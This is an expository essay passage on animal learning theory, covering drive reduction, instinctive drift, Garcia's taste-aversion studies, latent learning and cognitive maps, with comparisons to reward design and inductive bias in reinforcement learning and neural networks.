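When the rewards are added up, every drive between the first and the last cancels out. Suppose two rats both start with a deficit of 10 and finish with none. One eats straight away, so its drives are 100, 0, 0 and 0. The other gets hungrier before it eats, so its drives are 100, 144, 144 and 0, and its rewards are −44, 0 and 144. The bigger reward for eating offsets the punishment for getting hungrier, so both rats' rewards total 100.

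With a discount of γ = 0.9, the first rat's total is still 100, but the second rat's is −44 + 0 + 0.81 × 144, or about 73. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. For any path that ends at the setpoint,

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

Because D₀ is fixed, the animal maximizes its reward by minimizing the discounted total of its later drives. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount. But discounting is necessary only because they define reward as a change in drive. If the reward at each step were instead minus the current drive, the hungrier path would have a lower total reward even without a discount.

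The proof also helps explain why animals act before they have any deficit, which puzzled Hull's critics. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature. When a cue came before each daily injection of alcohol, rats gradually learned to counteract the fall, and after eight days their temperature hardly dropped. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Warming up in advance doesn't reduce any drive at the time, but it makes the later deviation smaller, so a learner that maximizes its total discounted reward will learn to do it.

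### A cue for salt

A sudden new need can show whether an animal stores the value of a cue or works it out afresh. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always came before a squirt into the mouth of water about three times as salty as seawater. Another came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

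After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that made them deficient in sodium. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so they had never been deficient before. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared that day. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day, although such salty water had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the other two levers as before, so the injections had not simply made them more active. After their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less.

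A model-free learner with one stored value for each cue could not do this. Fifty unpleasant squirts would have left the salt lever with a negative value, and the learner would have had to taste the salt again to correct it. Hull's multiplication wouldn't help, because a negative value times a positive drive is still negative. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the stored value. In the rat's usual state κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the formula leaves the value unchanged. If the stored value is −2 and a lack of sodium raises the logarithm to 3, the lever's value becomes 1. But κ must affect only the salt lever, so the rat has to remember which lever goes with the taste of salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the rat combines this memory with its current need when it sees the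 lever.

Animals don't always adjust this quickly. Robinson and Berridge discuss earlier studies in which rats with a new need for sodium didn't repeat actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while needing it. They suspect that a distinctive cue like the lever allows the faster adjustment. Old habits can also outlast a change in need. SSIB's *Ingestive Classics* describes rats that had learned to choose sugar over casein, a milk protein. When they lacked protein, they still chose sugar in the familiar situation, but in a new maze they learned to choose casein. So the salt study shows that rats can revalue a cue immediately, but not that they revalue everything they have learned.

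### Giving a machine needs

A programmer can also make a machine's reward depend on need. The reward function can take the machine's deficit as an input and return 19, 3 or −1 for the same unit of food. The state should also include the deficit, because otherwise the policy cannot distinguish hunger from fullness and the machine will learn only how rewarding food is on average. With both changes, the machine can use an ordinary learning algorithm to learn to eat only when food is worth eating.

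*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews work on agents of this kind. In simulations, agents that had to keep their internal states near a setpoint learned to move their bodies because they had to reach food. An agent with several needs faces a harder problem than one with a single goal. For example, once it has found water, it has to keep drinking there to control its thirst while still exploring for food. Yoshida and colleagues see such agents as a step towards robots that learn without a reward from outside their bodies, although a designer still chooses the setpoints and the drive function.

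A machine can therefore become satiated, but that doesn't guarantee it would pass the salt test. Suppose an agent's state includes its sodium level, but it has met the salt lever only at normal levels. If it stores values in a table, it has no experience with which to fill the entry for the salt lever at low sodium. A neural network would have to estimate the value from similar states, where the lever always led to something bad. A model-based agent could succeed by predicting that the lever leads to salt and calculating what salt is worth at its current sodium level. It would need to have information about how sodium deficiency changes the value of salt before it had ever been deficient, as the rats apparently did. Keramati and Gutkin sketch a model-based version of their theory, but Yoshida and colleagues note that most earlier studies used model-free learners.

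Developers who train language models usually give rewards that don't depend on need. A program that passes its tests, for example, scores 1 whether it is the model's first success or its thousandth. A model that passes every time stops learning, but it keeps producing programs that pass. This differs from satiation, in which a full rat stops pressing a lever for food even though it still knows how.

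### What a single number can express

Animals might have goals that no reward could capture, even if a designer can add any need to the state. But many computer scientists accept the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time.

In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current state and action. For example, a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. The designer accepts left in both or right in both, but not a mixture. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for turning left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ those in the second. The two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two mixtures earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The acceptable policies' combined total equals the mixtures' combined total, so if the acceptable policies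 tie for the highest reward, the mixtures must tie with them. The designer can solve the problem by adding the robot's first turn to the state and rewarding a second turn that matches it, much as a designer can add hunger to the state.

Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out in 2023 exactly when a reward can represent a set of preferences. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, list the five conditions:

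- Completeness: the agent can compare any two outcomes.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event before two outcomes shrinks the difference between them by a fixed discount.

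Hamidi and Deacon accept that having several needs does not break these conditions, since Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines them into one number. They argue that limits do break them. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its average risk of attack at or below 1 per cent. A far field offers 10 units of food and a 2 per cent risk, and a near field offers 2 units and no risk. The best plan is to visit each field half the time, for an average of 6 units and a 1 per cent risk. But whatever rewards a designer assigns to the fields, this plan earns their average, so it can never earn more than always visiting the field with the higher reward. The animal's preferences also violate independence, because it prefers always visiting the near field to always visiting the far one, yet prefers splitting its visits equally to always visiting the near field.

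Adding more information to the state doesn't help here, because the limit applies to an average over many trips rather than to any single trip. Designers can state such a limit separately from the reward. It is less clear whether animals have goals of this form. Hamidi and Deacon point out that the body has lethal limits, but a designer can represent death in an ordinary reward function as a very large penalty. Their argument applies only to an animal that caps its average risk, not to one that accepts more danger for enough food.

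## Can any behaviour be taught with any reward?

Meehl treated his hungry cat, which would eat the liver instead of carrying it to a box, as an exception. Many psychologists of his time expected such exceptions to be rare. In 1956 the American psychologist Gregory Kimble claimed that an experimenter could condition just about anything an animal can do to any stimulus it can perceive. If so, it hardly matters which animal, response or reinforcer a psychologist studies. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, calls this approach general-process learning theory. Its supporters thought they could discover universal principles of learning by watching rats press levers or pigeons peck keys.

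According to the theory, animals can learn any combination of stimulus, response and reinforcer about equally well, and all learning follows the same laws. These claims are separate, because animals might learn some combinations much faster than others even if the same laws govern all of them.

### Animals that stopped doing what they had learned

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a company in Arkansas that trained animals for fairs, zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they reported training over 6,000 animals of 38 species, including reindeer, porpoises and whales. Much of the training worked, but the same kind of failure kept recurring.

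The Brelands wanted a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a coin. When it also had to let go of the coin, the raccoon rubbed it against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before dropping it and getting its food. With two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The raccoon got no food for rubbing the coins, but it did so more and more, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

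Pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five for each reward. A pig would do this quickly at first, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, root at it with its snout, toss it in the air and root at it again. Eventually it needed about 10 minutes to carry four coins about 6 feet. The Brelands made the pig much hungrier in case it had not been hungry enough, but the rooting still grew stronger, and the pig worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat in a day. They saw the same problem in pig after pig.

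Chickens had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. About 20 per cent of them began to grab the capsules, drag them back into the cage and pound them on the floor, which brought no food. Some did this with over half of their capsules. The chickens had first learned to peck stationary capsules correctly, and the trouble almost always started only when the capsules began to roll down the slide. Other chickens learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat at a ball. When the Brelands removed the cage that kept these chickens off the playing field, the birds chased the ball and pecked it in every direction, although they had never been able to reach it before.

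Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift, and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". They argued that when an animal has strong instinctive behaviours close to the trained response, these gradually displace it, even if the animal then gets its food later or not at all. The new behaviours resembled how each species gets food in nature. Pigs root for it, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. The raccoon's rubbing might serve to strip the shell from a crayfish.

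The delay makes these cases hard to reconcile with the law of effect. A pig that carried its coin straight to the bank would have got its food sooner and with less effort, so reinforcement should have favoured carrying. Hull's formula can explain why hunger made the rooting worse. If a pig's habit strength is 0.6 for rooting and 0.5 for carrying, raising its drive from 10 to 40 widens the gap from 1 to 4. But the formula doesn't explain how rooting became the stronger habit.

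Skinner's earlier work may explain one of the Brelands' cases. Chickens had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds to get food, and over half of them scratched vigorously at the floor while they waited. The Brelands turned this into a "dancing chicken" exhibit, in which a chicken might make over 10,000 needless scratches in a day. In 1948 Skinner had described pigeons that developed odd rituals when they were fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did. He argued that the food reinforced whatever each bird happened to be doing when the food arrived. The Brelands accepted that this might explain the chickens' scratching, but not the behaviour of the pigs or the raccoon.

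The Brelands' cases are only anecdotal evidence. The Brelands chose them from among their failures, had no comparison groups, and gave few counts of how many animals drifted. Most of the chickens handled the capsules correctly.

An experimenter can also mistake an inherited behaviour for a learned one. *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* (Garcia, 1981) describes a 1946 experiment in which Guthrie and Horton put cats in a transparent box with a pole that released the door. Cat after cat rubbed against the pole in much the same way, and most psychologists concluded that escape had reinforced the rubbing. In 1979 Moore and Stuttard put cats in a similar box with no way out and no reward for rubbing. The cats still rubbed against the pole, just as pet cats rub against the legs of people arriving home.

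### Which cues go with which outcomes

The Brelands' animals had trouble with particular responses. John Garcia found that rats also learn about some cues more readily than others, depending on what follows the cue. In his studies, low doses of radiation seemed to make rats drink less in the radiation chamber but not in their home cages. The chamber had plastic water bottles and the cages had glass ones, so he suspected that the rats disliked the taste of the plastic. When he and his colleagues gave them saccharin-flavoured water in the chamber, the rats drank far less of it.

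Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared two kinds of cue and two kinds of punishment. Thirsty rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or lithium chloride, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the reverse.

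The result depended on which cue was paired with which punishment. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, taste would also have been the better cue for shock. If illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, it would have produced more avoidance of both kinds of cue. Garcia and his colleagues later got the same pattern with hungry rats, using the size and flavour of food pellets as the cues.

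Domjan points out that the original experiment had no control groups. In 1976 Rescorla and Holland suggested that illness might make rats warier of any taste, and shock warier of any sight or sound, without the rats connecting a cue with its outcome. Domjan and his colleague Miller found that this does happen, but only briefly. Shock made rats avoid unfamiliar lights and noises immediately afterwards, but not five minutes later. Illness from lithium made them avoid an unfamiliar taste 35 minutes later, but not after six hours.

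To rule out this effect, Miller and Domjan gave each rat a single pairing of one cue with one punishment. The next day the rat got the other punishment without the cue, so every rat in these groups had experienced both punishments. They tested the rats on the sixth day, long after the temporary wariness should have passed.

| Cue | When illness had followed it | When shock had followed it |
|---|---|---|
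| Sweet taste | Almost complete avoidance | No sign of learning |
| Light | No sign of learning | Almost complete avoidance |

Adult rats might have learned this bias, since a stomach ache follows eating more often than a pain in the foot does. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested rat pups one day after birth. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of a light. The pups avoided the taste after illness and the cardboard after shock, but not the other way round. Domjan thinks the bias probably has a strong genetic basis, though experience before birth could in theory explain it.

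The bias isn't absolute, since rats in other experiments have learned to avoid a taste that came before a shock. Domjan also counts fewer than a dozen studies of the full two-by-two effect, although there are about three thousand reports on taste aversion in general.

### Illness that comes hours later

Thorndike expected a delay of five hundred seconds to prevent his cats from learning. In a 1966 experiment, Garcia and his colleagues gave rats sweet water and then, after various delays, injected them with a drug that causes nausea. Delays of up to 30 minutes had little effect on how much the rats later avoided the water. Rats can also learn from a delayed benefit. Rats that lacked thiamine, a vitamin, came to drink more sweet water when they were injected with thiamine up to 30 minutes after drinking it. In *Learned taste aversions in rats as a function of delay*, Green and Rachlin made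 rats avoid saccharin by spinning them on a turntable up to nine hours after they drank it.

One theory is that rats can learn over such long delays because they link illness only with tastes. A rat sees and hears a great deal in the hours after a meal but may taste nothing else, so few other tastes compete with the meal. Domjan's newborn pups connected taste with illness when the injection came immediately, but not when it came 30 or 90 minutes later. This suggests that older rats need more than a bias towards tastes to learn over long delays.

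Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, studied how the brains of mice link a flavour to illness that comes later. The mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, and half an hour later the researchers injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Mice that were new to the drink avoided it two days later. Mice that had already drunk it on four days without getting ill still preferred it to water.

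The researchers then recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala, part of a brain region involved in learning about danger. The new flavour activated 34 per cent of these neurons, while water activated 11 per cent. Nearly all the flavour neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, so the brain evidently did not bridge the delay by keeping them active. Half an hour later, the researchers stimulated hindbrain neurons that signal malaise. The flavour neurons fired again, while those that had responded to water mostly did not. The flavour neurons that responded most strongly to this stimulation also responded more strongly to the drink in a later test.

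Stimulating the hindbrain neurons instead of giving lithium also made mice avoid a new flavour, but not a familiar one. After these neurons were destroyed, illness no longer selectively reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less. This is good evidence that the hindbrain neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the flavour neurons' renewed firing itself creates the aversion. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* (2025) reports that silencing the same type of hindbrain neuron only during drinking also prevented the aversion, so these neurons do more than signal the illness.

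Zimmerman and colleagues describe the renewed firing as a built-in prior, meaning that malaise reactivates the brain's record of a recent flavour rather than of everything that has happened since. They also found that a new flavour triggers a chemical change in the amygdala that outlasts the firing, and suggest that this change might mark the neurons for later. They call such a mark an eligibility trace, the reinforcement learning term for a fading record of recent states or actions whose values a later reward can update.

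### Preparedness and defence reactions

In 1966 the American psychologist Martin Seligman ate steak with béarnaise sauce and vomited about six hours later. Although he learned that a stomach flu was going around, the sauce tasted foul to him for at least 13 years. He developed no aversion to the steak or the white plates. Seligman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that Garcia's results appeared a few weeks later and that one leading theorist thought them very unlikely.

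In 1970 Seligman proposed that animals are prepared to learn some associations, unprepared for others and contraprepared for others. He measured preparedness by how much training an animal needs before it reliably shows that it has learned. Rats are prepared to associate taste with illness, and may need only one bout of illness to avoid a taste. Animals need more training to learn unprepared associations, and they learn contraprepared ones only with great difficulty, if at all. *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, the Spanish translation of his paper, lists examples from standard experiments. Pigeons learn to peck a lit key even when pecking doesn't affect whether they get grain, but cats struggle to learn to lick themselves to escape from a box, and dogs do not learn to yawn for food.

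Preparedness is open to the same charge of circularity as reinforcement if quick learning is the only evidence for it. Psychologists need a separate reason to expect it, such as how the species lives. Rats eat many kinds of food and risk poisoning, so it makes sense that they would associate illness with taste. Seligman had hoped for research of this kind, comparing associations across species and ways of life. A decade later he considered his paper a failure because researchers had focused on similarities between species instead.

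Also in 1970, the American psychologist Robert Bolles proposed that animals have species-specific defence reactions, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, which danger triggers without any training. He argued that a mouse that had to discover by trial and error how to avoid an owl would probably die before it learned. According to MDWiki's *Robert C. Bolles*, the theory holds that many avoidance behaviours are elicited reactions, not behaviours that an animal emits and reinforcement then strengthens. An animal should therefore learn quickly to avoid a shock if the experimenter requires one of these reactions, and slowly or never if another behaviour is required.

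A lever press can be easy to teach a rat with food and hard to teach with shock, because a frightened rat tends to freeze, which is incompatible with pressing. A rat can learn in a few trials to run out of a compartment before a shock, but many rats need very long training to learn to press a lever to prevent one, and some never learn. Punishing the wrong defence reaction can help. In experiments where animals had to jump a hurdle to escape from a signal for shock, they did better if they had been punished once, at the start, for staying still.

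### Do the same laws still apply?

Some behaviourists took the Brelands' paper as an attack. In a 2001 interview reported by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland recalled that Skinner at first thought she and Keller were abandoning his approach. She said they had only wanted people to look at other animals again. The couple went on training animals by reinforcement. Skinner replied in print in 1977 that inherited and learned behaviour can each intrude on the other. The Brelands had described inherited behaviour displacing learned behaviour, but he argued that human culture is full of learned behaviour that suppresses inherited behaviour. This is a fair general point, but it doesn't help a trainer predict which behaviour will prevail.

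In 1979 the psychologist Alexandra Logue argued that taste aversion follows the same laws as other learning, with different parameters. On this view, longer delays weaken all learning, but taste learning weakens much more slowly. Some of the evidence fits this view. Larger doses of radiation give rats stronger aversions, and familiar flavours make poorer cues than new ones, as familiar sounds do in other experiments.

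One of Garcia's results is harder to explain this way. When two cues come before the same outcome, animals usually learn less about the weaker cue than they would if it came alone. With illness, a strong taste can have the opposite effect on a weak smell. Rats did not learn to avoid a smell presented alone if illness came 30 minutes later. But if they had smelled it together with a taste, they avoided the smell even when illness came two hours later. Changing how quickly learning fades with delay would not produce this reversal. Logue may still be right about most features of taste aversion, but this one seems to need an extra rule.

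### When a food cue competes with training

Instinctive drift may not need a new law of learning. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams gave pigeons grain after a key lit up, but cancelled the grain whenever a pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking even though it only lost them food, so food could not have been rewarding the pecks. More likely, the light had become a signal for food, as Pavlov's metronome had, and pigeons peck at such signals. The Brelands' coins also came before food for weeks, so the pigs may have begun to treat them like food and root at them.

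Dayan, Niv, Seymour and Daw modelled this competition in *The Misbehavior of Value and the Discipline of the Will* (2006). Their simulated animal learns which actions earn reward, but it also has a fixed tendency to respond to whatever predicts reward. In a simplified version, suppose that the pigeon's choice gives a weight of 0.4 to what it has learned about each action and 0.6 to the innate response. Holding back earns food worth 1, and pecking earns 0. If V is the proportion of lights that food follows, then

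strength of holding back = 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

strength of pecking = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × V

When food follows every light, V is 1 and pecking is the stronger response, at 0.6 to 0.4. But each peck cancels the food, so V falls and the light becomes less attractive. The two strengths are equal when V is about 0.67. If V settles there, the pigeon loses a third of its food, even though it has correctly learned that pecking earns nothing.

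A pig that roots at its coin delays its food but still gets it, so the coin remains a good signal for food and the rooting is less likely to fade. Hunger makes the food worth more, which makes the coin more attractive. The model therefore accounts for the two strangest facts about the pigs. It does not predict which innate response a cue will trigger, so a trainer would still need to know that pigs root and raccoons rub. It also does not explain why the chickens pecked stationary capsules correctly but dragged rolling ones into the cage. Perhaps the moving capsules looked more like prey.

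If this account is right, pigs, pigeons and raccoons could all learn by the same laws, but Kimble was still wrong to think a trainer could teach them nearly any response equally well.

### Biases in neural networks

Neural networks also learn some things more easily than others. Computer scientists call a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others its inductive bias. Every learner that generalises needs one, because many rules fit any limited set of examples.

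One source of bias is the network's architecture, the way its parts connect. Suppose a taste and a light always come together before illness, and a simple network predicts the illness by multiplying each cue by a weight and adding the results. If both weights start at 0 and each cue enters the network as a 1, training changes the weights equally, and each cue accounts for half of the final prediction. Unlike Miller and Domjan's rats, the network will then predict illness from the light alone.

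If the designer scales the light's input down to 0.1, its weight changes a tenth as fast, and each unit of weight adds a tenth as much to the prediction. The light therefore contributes a hundredth as much as the taste, which accounts for about 99 per cent of the prediction. The network would reproduce the rats' pattern if it also had a second set of connections for shock, in which the taste was scaled down instead.

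The training data can also create a bias. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to recognise objects by texture. The networks usually classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A network trained on images with scrambled textures relied more on shape.

A network's initial weights matter too, because reward can act only on the actions the policy tries. In the earlier example with two actions, the average change in A's logit is *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of A. That is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001, so with the same reward, A's logit changes about 250 times more slowly at first. By Seligman's measure, the network is much better prepared to learn an action that it already takes often. Pretraining largely determines which actions a language model takes often, and a tuned model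 may later revert to its pretrained behaviour.

None of these biases comes from ancestors that had to find food or avoid poison. A designer can change the architecture, the data or the initial weights and see the effect, whereas psychologists have to infer why rats associate illness with taste from studies of newborn pups and comparisons between species. The usual training of language models has no counterpart to that bias. A response's single score applies to all its tokens, so the update does not single out one kind of token as the likely cause of a failure.

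A policy-gradient learner would also be unlikely to drift as the pigs did. If carrying a coin earned it a higher return than rooting, each update would on average make carrying more likely, whatever the policy initially favoured. To reproduce the pigs' behaviour, a programmer would have to add something that competes with the reward, such as the innate response to food cues in the model by Dayan and his colleagues.

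## Can an animal learn without being rewarded?

Under Meehl's Strong Law of Effect, animals learn no response without a reinforcer. When he stated it in 1950, psychologists had already argued for two decades about rats that seemed to learn a maze before finding any food in it.

### Rats that knew the maze before they found food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at the University of California, ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end every day. Another first found food there on the third day, and the last group on the seventh. Until then, Blodgett fed these two groups in their home cages some time after the run. They kept making many errors while the maze held no food, but their errors fell sharply soon after they first found some. Blodgett called this latent learning, learning that doesn't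 show in an animal's behaviour until the animal has a use for it.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, also at California, published a larger experiment in 1930. Their maze had 14 junctions, each with one way onward and one blind alley. They compared three groups of hungry rats over 17 days. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* plots the rats' errors.

| Group | Days 1–10 | Days 11–17 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
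| Always fed | Food at the end | Food at the end | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell a little |
| Fed from day 11 | No food | Food at the end | Fell a little, then dropped sharply on day 12 |

The timing of the drop is the main evidence for latent learning. The food was at the end of the maze, so on day 11 the rats found it only after making that day's errors, and day 12 was the first run it could affect. By then these rats had eaten in the maze once and the always-fed rats 11 times, yet the two groups did about equally well. The always-fed rats had improved only gradually after their first meal. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had learned much of the layout on the earlier runs, and that the food gave them a reason to use it.

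The comparison isn't perfect, because Tolman and Honzik took two of the groups from one study and the third from another. But Blodgett had already found the same sudden drop with a different maze.

### How behaviourists explained the drop

One reply was that the rats had received rewards other than food in the maze. At the end of each run, the experimenter took the rat out, and it later ate in its home cage. If rats like leaving a maze, they would have received a small reward each day for the turns that led to the exit. The rats that were never fed in the maze improved a little, which fits this explanation.

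*Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that helps to test whether being removed from a maze is a reward. Two groups of rats explored a maze without food for five days. The experimenters removed rats in the first group when they reached the place where food would later be. The second group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed them from anywhere in the maze. Once there was food, the first group learned the route to it best, as expected if removal is a reward. But the second group also learned better than rats that had never explored the maze, although removal had not favoured any particular route. Removal may therefore have helped, but it does not explain all of the learning.

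If a behaviourist added that exploring is itself rewarding, the explanation would be circular without a separate measure of that reward, just like explaining the behaviour of Butler's monkeys by a drive to explore.

Another reply was that food had changed the rats' performance and not their knowledge. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* lists incentive, alongside habit strength and drive, among the quantities Clark Hull used to predict responses. Incentive depends on the reward the animal has been getting. In his later theory, Hull multiplied all three:

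tendency to respond = habit strength × drive × incentive

Suppose that small rewards have given a rat a habit strength of 0.6 for the correct turn at a junction and 0.5 for the wrong one, and that its drive is 40. With an incentive of 0.1, the two tendencies are 2.4 and 2.0. If food raises the incentive to 1, they become 24 and 20. Hull assumed that tendencies fluctuate at random, so the rat would often make errors when the gap was 0.4 but far fewer when it was 4. Its errors could therefore drop overnight even though its habits had hardly changed.

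Kenneth Spence, who developed Hull's approach, went further and proposed that an animal forms a habit just by making a response in a situation, while reward affects only incentive. This version explains latent learning easily, but it contradicts the Strong Law. After that, psychologists mostly disagreed about whether a rat learns a set of turns or the layout of a place.

Spence's own experiments with Ronald Lippitt gave evidence for both sides. In one, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ran in a Y-shaped maze with food in one arm and water in the other. They visited both arms equally often. When the experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, the hungry rats tended to choose the food arm on their first run and the thirsty rats the water arm. A general rise in incentive would not explain this, because it would strengthen both habits equally. In the other experiment,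 published in 1946, the rats were thirsty during training and found water in one arm and food in the other. When they were later hungry instead, they still went to the water. Either they had not learned where the food was, or their habit of going to the water was too strong.

In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and found that they often left out these complications. Textbooks claimed that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning does not require reinforcement, and that no behavioural theory could explain the results. They also described Skinner as a stimulus-response theorist who thought reinforcement was necessary for learning. Jensen considers all of these claims mistaken. For example, Skinner's definition of a reinforcer does not rule out other causes of behaviour change. Jensen is right that "beyond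 doubt" is too strong, but the explanations that treat reinforcement as necessary depend on rewards that the experimenters did not measure.

### Cognitive maps and the sunburst maze

Tolman set out his own explanation in a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, stimulus-response theorists compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought the brain first turns these signals into a "cognitive-like map of the environment", which shows routes and how places are related, and that the animal uses this map to decide where to go.

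Tolman distinguished narrow maps, which cover little more than one route to a goal, from broad maps, which also cover the surroundings. A rat with either kind can run the usual route, so an experimenter can tell the two kinds of map apart only by changing something, such as the rat's starting place or the path.

Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish had published a test of this kind in 1946, using what psychologists now call the sunburst maze. Rats learned to cross a round table, enter a corridor on the far side and follow a path with several turns to a box of food. The experimenters then blocked the corridor and added 18 new paths that spread out from the table like rays. About 36 per cent of the rats chose the path that ended close to where the food had been, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns would have no reason to prefer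 that path.

The rats could also have taken the same path simply by walking towards a lamp that had shone near the food during training and shone again during the test. Turning habits might have influenced their choice too. A later team found that rats preferred paths on the food's side of the maze, but not when their training route had equal numbers of left and right turns and ended with a left.

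Later attempts to repeat the result mostly failed. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed a dozen replications with rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects took the shortcut in only 17 per cent of the experiments. In 32 per cent they favoured paths next to the original one, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. In most of the others they chose unremarkable paths or repeated responses that had earned a reward before. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that psychology textbooks do not mention the later studies, so readers easily take Tolman's result as final.

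These failures don't show that rats lack maps. In *Evidence for flexible navigation strategies* (2022), people in a virtual copy of the maze also followed the route they had learned or headed for the light. People can learn the layout of a place, so a subject may have a map without using it to take a shortcut. Still, the sunburst maze is weak evidence for maps, and the case for latent learning does not depend on it.

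Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that many psychologists and philosophers wrongly see Tolman's article as a clean break with behaviourism because they read later ideas about mental representation into it.

### Mice that explore on their own

Recent experiments give animals more freedom and record every choice. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice roam a branching maze, where the mice made about 2,000 decisions an hour. After 10 rewards, mice were making 10-bit choices correctly, equivalent to picking one of 1,024 equally likely options. The researchers estimate that this is about 1,000 times faster than learning in standard experiments with two options. Many mice improved suddenly, from one minute to the next.

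How fast a mouse learns does not by itself show that it learned anything before its first reward. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used computer models of mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth to investigate when the learning happened. The results suggest that much of it took place before the first reward, while the mice were building a model of the maze. This evidence is indirect because it depends on how well the computer models fit the mice.

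*Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* offers more direct evidence. Mice explored a new arena with a shelter and more than one route to it. When a threat later appeared, they tended to escape by the shortest route. They had learned the routes before anything frightened them, so relief from danger could not have reinforced the choice. Being in the shelter might have been mildly rewarding, but a mouse could not learn from that alone which route was shorter.

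### Chomsky's review of Skinner

The American linguist Noam Chomsky made a broader attack on reinforcement in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*. Skinner had tried in the book to explain speech using principles from experiments with rats and pigeons. Chomsky argued that these principles either failed or lost their meaning when applied to speech.

Skinner wrote that people can be reinforced by talking to themselves, and that a writer can be reinforced by reaching readers centuries later. But by then the writer is dead, so reaching those readers cannot make the writer write more often. Chomsky concluded that "reinforced by" here means only that the person likes, wants or hopes for something.

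He made the same complaint about "stimulus". Skinner could say that some subtle property of a painting causes a viewer to say "Dutch". But if the viewer had said instead that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low, Skinner would have had to name a different property each time. A psychologist who has to hear a remark before identifying its cause cannot predict the remark. Postman found much the same problem in Thorndike's law.

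Chomsky also argued that children learn language without systematic reinforcement. An immigrant's child can pick up a new language from other children in the street, and children learn words from television and books. They understand and produce sentences they have never heard, so nobody can have reinforced those sentences. Chomsky cited the research on latent learning as evidence that even rats can learn without reinforcement.

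In a 1970 reply to Chomsky, the American psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale described Skinner's book as a hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also govern speech. On this view, "stimulus" and "reinforcement" keep their usual meanings, and psychologists cannot yet name the cause of a remark in advance because they know too little about the speaker's history. MacCorquodale also objected that Chomsky had attacked a mixture of theories that Skinner did not hold, including Hull's drive reduction. Skinner had never claimed that parents must reinforce speech carefully or on purpose. A child who asks for milk and gets it has been reinforced for asking, even if no one meant to teach her.

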